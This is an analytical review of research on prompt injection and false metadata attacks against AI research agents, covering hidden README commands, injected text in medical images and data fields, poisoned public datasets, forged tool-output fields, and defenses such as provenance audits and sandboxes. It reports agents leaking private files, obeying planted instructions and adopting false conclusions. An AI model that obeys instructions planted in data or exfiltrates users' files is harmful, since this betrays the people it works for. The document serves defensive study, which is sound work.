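Wording affected how often the agent complied. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* reports a rate of about 84% for direct commands, and the agent was more likely to skip steps presented as optional. The article also reports 91% when the instruction was two links away from the README. This is above the 85% maximum given in the paper's abstract, and the article doesn't explain the difference.

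The agent carried out some actions much more often than others. When the instruction was in the README itself, the agent uploaded the private file through an ordinary application in six of seven trials, but sent it by e-mail in only one of seven. The samples are very small, but the gap persisted when the instruction was in a linked file. Kao and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to treat e-mail as risky but did not recognize the same risk in a file transfer.

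In a separate simulation with 150 trials per model, GPT-4o, GPT-oss-20b, Gemini Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the injected instructions in 46% to 79% of trials. An attack counted as successful if the model called a function that would have leaked data, even though nothing left the computer, so these rates are not comparable with the 85%. Another agent, OpenDevin, also obeyed without leaking data. It found the private file and issued the command to send it, but its sandbox blocked the connection.

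Kao and colleagues state that all four complete agent systems they tested attempted the injected instructions 100% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with their main experiment, in which the Claude agent sometimes refused. The 100% figure may come from a smaller demonstration, and the 85% figure is better supported.

All these models are old by late-2026 standards, and the recent system cards suggest that current ones would resist more often. The task also favored the attacker, because an agent installing software is supposed to carry out the steps in the README, so a malicious step can look like part of the installation. An agent has much less reason to run anything when it opens a README only to find out what the columns of a table mean.

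People may also miss injected instructions. Fifteen participants each reviewed three of the altered READMEs, and none identified the injected instruction as suspicious. They were asked to suggest improvements to the text, not to look for attacks, so the result is better evidence about casual reading than about security review.

### A command in a source field

The experiment that most closely resembles an attack through a metadata field involves managing an electricity grid. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) studies a program that tracks electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation. At each step, a language model writes one sentence explaining the program's decision to a human operator.

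Every demand reading came with a text field naming its source. The imagined attacker controlled only this field and could not alter the numbers or see the model's prompt. In practice, an attacker might gain control of the field by compromising a system that supplies readings or by registering as a data source, which is similar to opening an account with a public repository and submitting a dataset.

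The researchers tried five standard kinds of injection on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini. One kind worked on GPT-4o, two on Claude and four on Gemini. The only kind that worked on all three made the model reveal information from earlier in its prompt, such as assumptions about the grid's capacity. An attempt to corrupt the structure of the data failed on all three.

These results support little beyond the claim that a source field can carry an effective command. Raval and colleagues say in one place that an attack counted as successful if it worked in a majority of attempts, but elsewhere they list one trial for each combination of attack and model. They do not give detailed trial counts, and they acknowledge that their chart and table differ on some results. They call this the weakest evidence in their paper and recommend repeating the experiment with proper counts.

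The model in this experiment could only write explanations, so the attacker would also need to see what the operator sees to benefit from the revealed information.

### Instructions in medical images

The oncology study behind the radiologists' warnings had larger samples and a clearer measure of success. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann and colleagues used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, with three patients for each of six types of image, including CT scans, skin photographs and microscope slides. They asked four models to describe the images and added instructions to report that nothing was wrong.

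The models sometimes missed the cancer even without an attack, so the researchers compared miss rates with and without injected text. GPT-4o's miss rate rose from 22% to 89%, which they recorded as an attack success rate of 67%. The success rates for the other models were 51% for Reka Core, 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33% for Claude 3 Opus. The paper reports 594 attacks in total, although the numbers beside these four rates add up to 509.

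Some attacks put the instruction in the text that accompanied the image, and others put it in the image itself or in an earlier one. An attacker who can change the user's text already has more access than one who supplies a data file, so the overall rates don't apply directly to files. Making the text in an image faint greatly reduced the Claude models' miss rates but had little effect on GPT-4o and Reka Core. A model can obey an injection only if it can read it, and header text that arrives as ordinary characters would not be hard to read in this way.

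The study remains good evidence that a medical setting did not make these four models ignore a harmful instruction. But all four are now obsolete, so it is a poor guide to how often a current model would obey one.

### Injections already in use

Injected instructions do appear outside the laboratory, but on a very small share of web pages. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 collection and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other sources brought the total to about 15,300. They searched for 3,963 known phrases and checked the matches, so they would have missed injections with unfamiliar wording.

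About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, such as headers, comments and metadata. Web authors are therefore already putting injections in the equivalents of a sequence file's header and comment lines. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of cases.

Many injections were meant for purposes other than theft. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to identify AI visitors, and roughly 1,500 to promote or damage a reputation. Site operators wrote four-fifths of the injections in the October 2025 collection. Another 2,124 were in content outsiders had contributed to a platform, such as job postings. A scientific repository similarly publishes outsiders' text, but the survey doesn't show whether anyone has put injections in one.

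Scientific manuscripts have carried hidden instructions too. In 2026, the organizers of ICML, a major machine-learning conference, had hidden instructions placed in manuscripts to detect reviewers who broke its rules on AI. *IntraGuard* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference rejected the submissions of 398 reviewers as a result. This is evidence that chatbots in everyday use acted on text hidden in a scientific document. The success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many other reviewers used a chatbot that ignored the text.

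Ma and colleagues measured how often their own version of the technique worked in 17,844 cases covering seven commercial chatbot settings and manuscripts from 12 venues. Hidden instructions to refuse the review or give a warning worked in 76% of cases, and hidden instructions to include a chosen marker in the review worked in 84%.

These rates are far higher than those in the 2026 system cards. One likely reason is that the requested actions were harmless. A model trained to resist data theft may still follow an instruction to add a phrase to a review. The researchers also designed their text specifically for manuscripts, and the chatbots had to read the whole document to review it.

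### From web pages to sequence files

No published study appears to test whether agents obey instructions inside FASTA, FASTQ, SAM, BAM or VCF files. One could exist without being widely known, since the field is new and moves quickly. Until such a test is available, any success rate for these formats is extrapolated from other kinds of text.

Scientific data files almost certainly expose agents to the same basic weakness, because a printed sequence header reaches the model in the same form as words from a web page. The source-field experiment and Kearns's X-ray records suggest that a metadata label doesn't reliably stop a model from following the text beneath it, and there is no good reason to think a FASTA definition line would be an exception.

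The rates carry over much less well. A command looks out of place in a sequence header, unlike in an installation guide, and this might make a model suspicious. But Anthropic's tests for Fable 5.1 concentrate on coding, computer use and web browsing. If developers also concentrate their training on those settings, models may have had little practice with commands in sequence headers. It is unclear which effect is stronger.

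Whether an agent obeys may depend more on the requested action than on the file format. The README agent usually refused to e-mail a private file, while chatbots readily added a marker to a review. Many choices in a scientific analysis, such as which release of a dataset to use, also look harmless. Tests that measure data theft may therefore underestimate how often an agent would follow an instruction that only changes its analysis.

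Injected instructions could be less effective when surrounded by a lot of text. Ma and colleagues note that models are more likely to overlook an instruction in a long manuscript than in a short document such as a résumé. A sequence file may contain millions of headers, and an agent might print only the first few.

The low single-digit rates in recent system cards are a more reasonable starting point for a current frontier model with ordinary tools than the 85% from the README study, which used an older model and a task that consisted of following instructions. They are still only a rough guide, particularly for requests that look like normal scientific work. A laboratory should expect higher rates if it runs an older or smaller model, or if its agent follows setup instructions from the same stranger who supplied the data.

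## False metadata that misleads agents without an instruction

An agent that ignores every command in a data file must still trust some of the descriptions there. For example, it has to trust the sample labels to compare treated samples with controls. If someone has swapped the labels, the analysis can run without an error message and still give a wrong result, and a filter that searches for commands will not detect the swap.

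Agents can make mistakes even when the metadata is accurate. In tests with *AgentCheck* (2026), a system that supplies agents with faulty tool output, five agents looking for India's current population received a figure from the 2011 census. Three presented it as current, although the output included the year. All five agents handled outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or missing data worse than any other category of fault, probably because such faults produce no error message.

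### Altered datasets in public repositories

Gyevnár and colleagues asked whether an adversary with no access to a scientist or the scientist's agent could decide the outcome of the research by uploading an altered dataset. They tested Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3.1 Pro), Codex (GPT-5.5) and Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.7) on five topics: hiring discrimination, immigration and fertility in Europe, the race of drivers stopped by police in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars in California, and the effect of generative AI on people's motivation.

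For each topic, the researchers copied genuine data, altered the copy and added misleading metadata such as a README. The hiring data ended in 2021, for example, so they added invented studies from later years and wrote a README that argued for the resulting trend. The three agents completed 450 runs, covering two opposite false conclusions per topic, three prompts and five repetitions. One researcher altered the data while another wrote the prompts independently, and no prompt mentioned a dataset.

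The team kept the altered data in private repositories on four platforms, including GitHub and Hugging Face, to avoid spreading misinformation. A search tool made these repositories look public to the agents, which had to try it before searching the wider internet. This setup may have made the altered data easier to find. But each search returned many datasets, and in spot checks the agents looked for datasets without being told to use the tool.

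The attack fully succeeded in 223 runs, about 59% of the 379 in which an agent retrieved the altered data. In another 9.78% of all runs, false results reached the report with a caveat or some sign of suspicion. Success rates differed greatly between agents.

| Agent | Full success | Flagged a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 62.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code | 55.33% | 4.67% |
| Codex | 31.33% | 11.33% |
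| All three | 49.56% | 6.0% |

A run counted as a "full success" if false results reached either its statistics or its conclusion without a caveat, so some of the 223 runs may have reported false figures without drawing the false conclusion. An AI model did the scoring, and its judgments agreed well with a human's on a random tenth of the runs.

The agents flagged a problem in only 27 of 450 runs. In 23 of these, they blamed poor methods or reporting errors, and in the other four they recognized deliberate manipulation. Some agents also gave the altered data credentials it did not have. One claimed that the study had been pre-registered, meaning that its authors had published their plan in advance, although the metadata contained no such claim.

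The share of runs with a false conclusion fell from 61.33% with the simplest prompt to 26.67% with the most critical one, but not because agents got better at detecting manipulation. Gyevnár and colleagues emphasize that agents with the critical prompt retrieved the altered data less often (76.67% of runs, down from 90.67%). That explains only part of the improvement, because the share with a false conclusion also fell among runs that retrieved the data, from about 68% to 35%. Agents often set the data aside because it did not suit the methods the prompt called for.

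All five topics were social, and the rate of full success ranged from 35.56% for self-driving cars to 68.89% for AI and motivation. The researchers note that agents may have firmer prior knowledge in the natural sciences, which would make them harder to mislead, but that altered data there may also take more expertise to spot. The 49.56% is therefore a poor estimate for gene expression data and could be too high or too low.

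### False text on its own

The false metadata apparently had some effect of its own, since agents sometimes doubted the genuine dataset for reasons that appeared only in the metadata. But Gyevnár and colleagues always altered the data too, so measuring that effect would require comparing their results with results from the same altered data and a neutral README.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested false text without altered data, though in web research rather than data analysis. They wrote documents that supported false conclusions but contained no instructions, then placed them among the sources available to agents that search the web and write long reports. The main tests covered 100 research tasks and six combinations of agent software and model. Without the documents, no report endorsed the false conclusion. With one document, an average of 54.7% of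 reports did, and adding more documents raised this to at most 61.0%.

Documents attributed to prestigious institutions misled the agents in 61.0% of cases, compared with 46.2% for obscure ones. Documents that looked like scientific papers misled them in 61.0% of cases, compared with 37.5% for those that looked like social media posts. In a separate test of Google's Gemini Deep Research, the rate was 54% for prestigious institutions and 8% for obscure ones. A false name in the sequencing center field could plausibly win an agent's trust in a similar way.

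These documents were probably more persuasive than most READMEs because each presented a complete case for its conclusion. A README usually accompanies data that an agent can examine. The study is still strong evidence that text can mislead agents without containing a command or accompanying altered data.

An inability to recognize false claims does not fully explain the failures. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search had each judged misleading, and three of those models powered the agents that accepted the false conclusions. Agents adopted the conclusion in 40.5% of cases when they met the document at the start, and in 85.5% when it arrived just before they wrote the report, which left little time to find contrary evidence.

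### Damaged and irrelevant files in bioinformatics

*BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ten common biological analyses. The best models completed nearly all the required steps when the files were sound. The researchers then damaged some input files, or added irrelevant ones as decoys, and ran GPT-5.2 in Codex CLI once on each task under each condition.

The agent noticed the damage in seven of the ten tasks, but most of that damage was obvious. In six of the seven, the researchers had replaced about 90% of the bases in some or all of the raw reads with N, which stands for an unknown base. The agent noticed only one of the four other kinds of damage, missing a results table filled with uninformative values, extra bases scattered through several genomes, and scrambled metadata.

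In the task with scrambled metadata, the agent had to find the mutation causing cystic fibrosis in a family. The metadata no longer matched the user's description, but the agent carried on and gave a wrong answer. In four runs with the original files, it had identified the same variant every time. Only the metadata had changed, so the scrambling probably caused the error, though this was only one run.

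Even when the agent noticed damage, it did not always stop. In three tasks it flagged the damaged reads and then tried to work around them, for instance by downloading other reference data. In a fourth it continued until a program failed.

The agent used a decoy in two of the ten tasks. In one, it selected genomes by filename ending and so included *E. coli* in a comparison of four genomes from a different group of bacteria. In the other, it used a virus database where the task required a bacterial one. Neither mistake required a false description, because the agent had not checked whether the files suited the biological question.

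Fa and colleagues call these results "suggestive" because they ran each condition only once. GPT-5.2 is about a year old. The experiment had no adversary, and random damage is less likely than a planned alteration to produce a particular false conclusion. A planned alteration could also be harder to notice, since an attacker would want the data to look normal.

### The provenance audit

In a second experiment, Gyevnár and colleagues tested two defenses that any scientist could add to an agent's instructions. The first was a persona, a description of the agent as an honest, rigorous and critical scientist. The second combined this persona with a provenance audit, a check of where a dataset came from and whether it agrees with related evidence. The audit had five parts:

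- finding credible papers that use the dataset
- examining signs of popularity, such as downloads and stars
- looking for statistical anomalies
- comparing the dataset with others on the same topic
- considering whether someone might have manipulated it

The researchers ran the simplest prompt again as a baseline, with 150 runs for each condition.

| Outcome | Baseline | Persona | Persona and audit |
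|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the altered data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| False results reached the report, with or without caveats | 77.33% | 55.33% | 8.67% |
| Agent flagged a problem | 8.0% | 30.67% | 77.33% |

Full success occurred in 16.67% of runs with the persona and in none of the 150 runs with the audit, though that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. Agents recognized the problems they found as deliberate manipulation in 58.67% of runs with the audit, compared with 14.0% under the persona alone.

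Agents with the audit still analyzed the altered data in 60 runs, and false results reached the report in 13 of them. Those reports raised some doubt about the data, but a reader who copies a number may not copy the warning. A stricter system would refuse to analyze any dataset that failed the audit, but it would sometimes block genuine data. The audit advised against genuine datasets in three cases (2.0%), all because of real statistical anomalies.

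Comparison with related datasets was the best predictor of a high-risk verdict, followed by statistical anomalies. Supporting papers and popularity were weaker predictors. But the agents based their verdicts on the same five checks, so the ranking mainly shows how much weight they gave each one. To learn which checks are necessary, someone would have to repeat the experiment, removing one check at a time.

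The three agents often missed different cases. When the researchers counted a problem as detected if any agent flagged it, detection under the audit rose from 77.33% to 96%. Running several agents costs more and would probably produce more false alarms, but it may be worthwhile when an important result depends on the dataset.

### An adversary who expects the audit

Gyevnár and colleagues did not redesign their altered datasets to pass the audit. They acknowledge that defending against more advanced adversaries might require further measures, which they did not test.

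Popularity is probably the easiest check to defeat. Three of the four platforms include the owner's own downloads in a dataset's download count, and fake accounts can make a dataset look popular. Searching for anomalies works best against careless forgeries that contain signs such as impossible values. Comparison with other datasets should be harder to defeat, provided the adversary doesn't control those too, but it can't help much when no comparable dataset exists.

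Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, provide good evidence that independent data matters more than checking itself. They left the source tables unchanged but altered the output of the tools that read them, for example by attaching a correct revenue figure to the wrong store. In 118 tasks with a GPT model, the altered output lowered the success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the agent software.

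When the alteration happened only once, a second attempt usually solved the problem. With Claude Haiku 4.5, repeating the task raised success from 89% to 100%. In a controlled test on three public tables, agents were right in 95 of 96 cases when they received clean evidence on the second attempt, and wrong in all 96 when the evidence was again corrupted in the same way.

In a larger set of 1,572 runs, the false output could recur when the agent checked its work. Tao and Yin found 101 cases in which an agent performed a relevant check and still adopted the wrong answer. In 78 of those, every relevant check had returned corrupted evidence. Most of the tables had fewer than a dozen rows, so these rates may not apply to real datasets. But an agent that rereads an altered dataset has much the same problem, because it will find the same false labels each time.

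Zhu and colleagues' defenses had the same weakness. In one of their two open-source agent systems, 60% to 76% of reports endorsed the false conclusion without a defense, depending on the model. A prompt urging the agent to verify its evidence lowered this to between 37% and 57%. When a second agent checked the finished report, the range was 20% to 58%, and with both defenses it was 15% to 62%. The second agent searched the same collection as the first, so it could find the false document again and treat it as confirmation.

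Agreement between sources can also mislead agents if the sources are few or share an origin. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that agents answering medical and financial questions often rely on only a few user-written pages.

The audit would probably still make an informed adversary's work harder, especially in a field with plenty of independent data. But there is no good reason to expect the success rate to stay at zero.

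### Text that passes for trusted metadata

A provenance audit also depends on the agent correctly reading who supplied each piece of information. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that agents can get this wrong. A tool's output often mixes fields that a service fills in, such as an account name, with text that outsiders write, such as comments. In agent data injection, an outsider's text imitates the structure of the output, and the model mistakes part of it for a field supplied by the service.

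Ordinary false metadata is a false statement in a field the writer is allowed to fill in. Agent data injection makes a statement appear to be in a field the writer cannot change. A parser would still assign the text to the correct field, but a model infers where each field begins and ends and can get this wrong.

Choi and colleagues treat forged metadata as a form of indirect prompt injection, alongside instruction injection. Of the four routes to harm, a forged field falls under false metadata when it only misstates a fact. If it makes a command seem authoritative and the agent carries out that command, the attack is also instruction injection.

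In one demonstration, a user asked Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to apply a fix recommended by a software project's maintainer, and the agents ran a stranger's command because they wrongly attributed it to the maintainer. They asked for approval first, but their explanations repeated the false attribution, so a user would have had little reason to refuse. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the researchers' reports.

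The team also tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on questions such as who wrote a particular comment. The models returned the attacker's information in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks on JSON data and in 33.3% to 100% of attacks on data from web pages.

The researchers then added 108 data injections to AgentDojo, the benchmark of personal-assistant tasks, and tried several defenses on an agent running GPT-5.2. Without added defenses, 49.1% of the data injections succeeded, compared with only 0.2% of AgentDojo's 935 existing instruction injections. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of attack, because developers had time to train models against the familiar instruction injections but not against the new data injections.

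| Defense | How it works | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Checks whether actions match the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans the task before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Randomization | Adds unpredictable labels to genuine field names | 28.7% |
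| CaMeL without tracking | Keeps outside text away from the model that chooses actions | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from and limits its use | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tool use with explicit rules | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence | 0% |

Prompt Guard caught 326 of the 935 instruction injections but none of the 108 data injections, which contained no suspicious commands. AlignmentCheck flagged 14 data injections but correctly identified the false data as the cause in only one. It had little to detect because the agent was still doing the user's task. Randomization often failed when the task involved processing a whole list, such as adding up transactions, because the agent included the false entry with the rest.

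The normal version of CaMeL might do better than its 23.1% result, since a bug caused it to lose track of where some data had come from. The strict version stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 86.5% with no added defense. Progent and randomization kept task completion above 80%.

Choi and colleagues did not test scientific files, and the six models they tested all date from 2025. Better separation of trusted and untrusted fields would help a research agent identify who submitted a dataset, but not whether their description of it was true. A laboratory also could not bar outside data from influencing an agent's answer, because a conclusion drawn from public data has to depend on what strangers submitted.

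## The argument from a writable field to harm, premise by premise

Text in a data file can cause harm only if six premises hold: an outsider can write the field, the text survives until an agent opens the data, the agent reads it, the agent obeys or believes it, the agent has permission to do damage, and nobody stops the result. The table rates the first four for scientific formats. It separates obeying from believing because the evidence for them differs.

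| Premise | Strongest evidence | Best objection | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider can write the field | Anyone with an account can submit data to the Sequence Read Archive | Curators review PDB entries, and strangers can't easily reach a hospital's scan headers | Shown for public repositories |
| The text survives | Repositories publish sample descriptions themselves, and Pope's markers lasted through a simulated workflow | Some programs discard most of a header, and Pope wrote the simulated stages | Shown for repository descriptions, partly shown for text inside files |
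| The agent reads it | Ikeda and colleagues had a model classify samples from their BioSample descriptions | Specialist tools can return a result without passing on the file's text | Shown for repository descriptions, partly shown for file headers |
| The agent obeys it | 31% of Kearns's attacks through X-ray record metadata succeeded | Current models usually resist injections in developers' tests | Partly shown for medical records, not shown for sequence files |
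| The agent believes it | Agents fully accepted false results in about half of Gyevnár and colleagues' runs | The researchers altered the data as well as the description | Partly shown |

The argument is weaker because its evidence comes from different formats, and a real attack needs every premise to hold for the same file. The evidence that outsiders can write to a field, that their text survives and that agents read it is strongest for repository descriptions, but no published study appears to test whether agents obey commands in them. Kearns tested obedience, but in records that an ordinary outsider could not have written.

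The argument is closer to complete for false metadata, because Gyevnár and colleagues' experiment covered every step from the hosting platform to the agent's report, though only for social questions.

### What deployed agents are allowed to do

Documentation for research agents shows what permissions they can have, but not how each laboratory has configured them. Stanford University (2026) reports that more than 10,000 laboratories use a prototype of Biomni, a biomedical research agent. In the README for the open-source release, snap-stanford's *Biomni*, the developers warn that code written by the model runs "with full system privileges". They advise users to isolate the code because it can reach files, the network and system commands. That release dates from April 2025 and differs from the web platform, so the warning may not apply to most of those laboratories.

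Hosted versions are more contained. Phylo, the company behind Biomni Lab, runs the agent's commands in managed sandboxes, but the sandboxes share a file system so that one can use another's output. Charles University in Prague runs Biomni in a container on its computing cluster. In *Biomni Web on Chimera*, the university tells users not to give the agent passwords or other secrets and says they are personally responsible for anything it does.

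Claude Science, a desktop research agent, starts with tighter limits. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science*, it writes and runs Python, R or shell code in a sandbox, and the user approves each new folder, network host and remote job. The sandbox blocks network connections except to approved sites. It also restricts which files the code can read, but Anthropic's *Core concepts* warns that these rules "aren't a guarantee". Even when they work, code in one project can read the saved outputs of the user's other projects.

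A research agent without any network access would be of limited use. Anthropic's *Network requirements* lists the sites that the sandbox can reach by default, including NCBI, UniProt, the PDB, GitHub and the main sources of software packages. The sandbox always blocks certain services that people commonly use to move data out of an organization. These defaults are sensible, but an agent might still send data to any permitted site. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw, since fixed, that let instructions hidden in a file make a different Claude product send out a user's files through a permitted site.

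Scientists may also have to give up protection to get their work done. Charles University's *Claude Science SANDBOX on Chimera* explains that users can't have both the sandbox and the tools for running jobs on the cluster in one session. The cluster tools need to start programs that the sandbox forbids.

Agents often work with a scientist's credentials too. Claude Science can store encrypted credentials for cloud storage and licensed literature. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for large scientific workflows on which the agent runs under the user's identity. The agent can't do anything the user couldn't, and the facility can trace every job to an account. But if the agent is misled, its jobs run under the user's name and use the user's computing allocation.

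*OpenAI4S* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source agent that keeps cloud and model-provider credentials out of the environment where its code runs. Some of its other defaults are weaker. If the agent can't set up its sandbox, it reports the problem and starts anyway, and its optional list of permitted sites is off.

### Agents that operate laboratory equipment

Some agents can also operate instruments. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* introduces a shared way for agents to control microscopes, robotic arms and machines that dispense liquids. Early users include the drug company Genentech and the HHMI Janelia research campus. Anthropic acknowledges that the model still needs expert oversight when dealing with physical problems. At Genentech, researchers had to explain to it that foam in a sample was causing errors it had taken for software bugs.

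*Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent being tested at a beamline in Berkeley, California, where scientists study materials with intense X-rays. In one recorded session, a scientist requested a scan in a single sentence, and the agent set it up and started it on the real equipment. The operator must confirm large motor movements and certain other high-stakes actions. Device controllers and separate hardware systems, rather than the agent, are responsible for safety, and they block unsafe commands from any source.

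Limits like these make physical damage less likely, but they don't prevent a pointless or misleading experiment. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) gives an example from an experiment on trapped ions. Its designers expected that hostile text in an experiment log might mislead the agent, so a filter checks every command before it reaches the hardware. The filter enforces limits such as maximum radio-frequency power, but it doesn't check whether the experiment makes sense.

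Designers don't always test such barriers against an attack. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that controls a machine for coating mirrors with thin films. The control software enforces limits on what the agent may do, but "no one has tried to break that boundary on purpose." Several other rules, including human approval for a new pair of materials, are project policy and are not built into the machine.

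The systems described above show that agents have permission to do damage. The best objection is that well-designed systems withhold the most dangerous permissions, but only some of those described do so. Even without special permission, an agent can put a false conclusion in its report, because its task is to write the report.

### Whether anyone would stop the result

The best evidence that human approval can fail comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each as the number grew. The percentage does not show that users approved harmful actions, since most requests were probably reasonable. Measuring that would require mixing harmful requests with ordinary ones and counting how often users refused the harmful ones.

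Users of Anthropic's Claude Science can grant access once, for a conversation, for a project or globally. A scientist who approves access globally for a harmless task may not get another chance to object if a hostile file later leads the agent to use that access.

Other systems require approval at more carefully chosen points. On the *PegasusAI Studio* platform, the agent can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but must ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs chemical analyses. A person approves the objective, method, samples and maximum number of runs once, and the agent then works within those limits. This requires much less attention than approving every run, but the person has to notice any problem at the start or step in later.

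Automated checks also have gaps. The reviewer in Claude Science compares the agent's claims with the record of what it ran, but doesn't repeat the analysis. It could catch an invented number, but would be less likely to catch a correct calculation on falsely labelled samples. Zhang and colleagues offer an optional check in which a model examines code before it runs, but if that model is unavailable, the code runs anyway.

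The strongest objection to this premise is that science has further safeguards. A colleague may find the result implausible, or another laboratory may fail to reproduce it. But these safeguards are slow, and they can't undo the theft of a file. The premise is only partly shown, because no published study appears to have documented an instruction planted in a scientific file getting past the people in a working laboratory.

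### Putting numbers on the chain

Suppose an outsider has already written to the field, and each of the other five premises has a 50% chance of holding, which is an invented figure. If the premises are independent, the chance of harm is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. This supports the sceptic, because harm can be unlikely even when each step leading to it is plausible.

But an agent may read many files. Suppose each file independently has a 1% chance of causing harm. The chance that none of 100 files causes harm is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

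The 3% applies to a single hostile file. The 63% holds only if every file carries a 1% risk, and most files in a public repository are presumably honest. If one file in 10,000 were hostile, and each hostile file had a 1% chance of succeeding, an agent reading 100 random files would face a total risk of about 0.01%. The 63% is more relevant to an attacker whose dataset reaches 100 agents and who needs to mislead only one.

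If the premises are not independent, multiplying their average probabilities can understate or overstate the risk. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of laboratory, and each of the five premises has a 10% chance of holding in careful ones and a 90% chance in careless ones. The average for each premise is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives about a 3% chance of harm. The actual average is about 30%, because the weaknesses occur together. They also occur together at Charles University, where the session with more power over the cluster is the one without a sandbox. On the *PegasusAI Studio* platform, by contrast, actions with larger consequences get more scrutiny. Where that is the rule, multiplying the averages overstates the risk.

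Files aren't independent either, so further attempts add less than the simple formula suggests, as with the repeated attacks on Opus 4.6. On a benchmark of injection attacks, Anthropic reports a success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 of roughly 0.1% on a single attempt and 5–6% within 100 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the rate within 100 would be about 9.5%.

If 100 laboratories use the same agent and read the same file, they might all fail together or not at all. If each has a 1% risk, the chance that any laboratory is harmed would then be 1%, compared with 63% if failures were independent, but the harm would affect all 100. If their agents had different weaknesses that rarely overlapped, the chance of at least one failure could exceed 63%. In every case, the expected number of affected laboratories is one, but a simultaneous failure could be much harder to recognize and repair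 because no unaffected laboratory would have a different result to compare.

### Combining the routes

Unlike an exploit of a memory error in a parser, instruction injection depends on the model following the injected instructions and requires no flaw in the parser. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that agents can cause harm even when they use their tools correctly and nobody exploits a software vulnerability. Chu similarly notes that a series of individually authorized actions can cause harm.

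The routes are therefore mainly alternatives, and closing one leaves the others open. Suppose a laboratory faces a 2% chance of harm through a parser flaw and an independent 1% chance through injection. The chance of harm through at least one route is about 3%, while the chance that both succeed is 0.02%. An attacker who could use either route alone would usually do worse by choosing an attack that requires both.

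Chu argues that a control at one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another. This is a good reason not to expect a filter for hostile instructions to find a malformed file. The argument concerns detection, so it doesn't rule out a sandbox, which can help against both routes by limiting damage.

No published case appears to combine a parser flaw with instruction injection in a scientific pipeline. The Hugging Face intrusion combined an HDF5 feature with a flaw in ordinary software, but did not depend on a model obeying text in a file. Choi and colleagues combined a false attribution with a command, but in software development. The lack of a published scientific case is weak evidence that such an attack is impossible, partly because researchers usually test one route at a time to learn what caused the result.

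### Easier ways to do harm

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that many attackers would bother. An attacker who wants a false result in the literature can invent data and publish it under their own name, as dishonest scientists did long before research agents existed. One who wants a laboratory's files can steal a password or trick an employee. None of these methods depends on an agent choosing a particular dataset and reading the right field.

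An exercise at Anthropic supports this view. A researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a prompt that contained hidden instructions to steal credentials. The employee ran it, and when the company repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude carried out the theft 24 times. That rate isn't directly comparable with the benchmark's 0.1%, because here the instructions came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey. But it suggests that deceiving a person can be a far more reliable way to misuse an agent than planting text in a file.

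The sceptical view is most convincing for attacks that target one particular laboratory. No public report appears to describe a laboratory harmed by text in a scientific data field, and most laboratories would be wise to fix weak passwords and unpatched software first.

It is less convincing when the attacker doesn't care who is affected, because a public dataset can reach many agents with little extra effort, while a stolen password opens only one account. Fraud and false metadata also overlap as explanations. An invented dataset with a persuasive README is ordinary fraud, and agents that accept it without checking could spread its results much further than its author could alone.

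## Defenses that act on the agent and their evidence

Most defenses for agents try to keep the model from obeying instructions in untrusted text, or to limit the damage if it does. Researchers have tested them mainly on office tasks, web pages and short text exercises, so it is unclear how well the results apply to scientific data files.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers can train a model to give some sources more authority than others. Wallace and colleagues proposed such an instruction hierarchy in 2024. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's current version, which ranks the system's instructions first, then the application developer's, then the user's, and finally anything in a tool's output. The model should consider the instructions in that order, with each one narrowing the range of acceptable responses, and ignore any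 that are incompatible with those above them.

Read literally, this rule covers only conflicting instructions. If a scientist asks for an analysis without specifying which release of a dataset to use, a README's instruction to use the second release doesn't conflict with the request, so an agent could follow it without breaking the rule.

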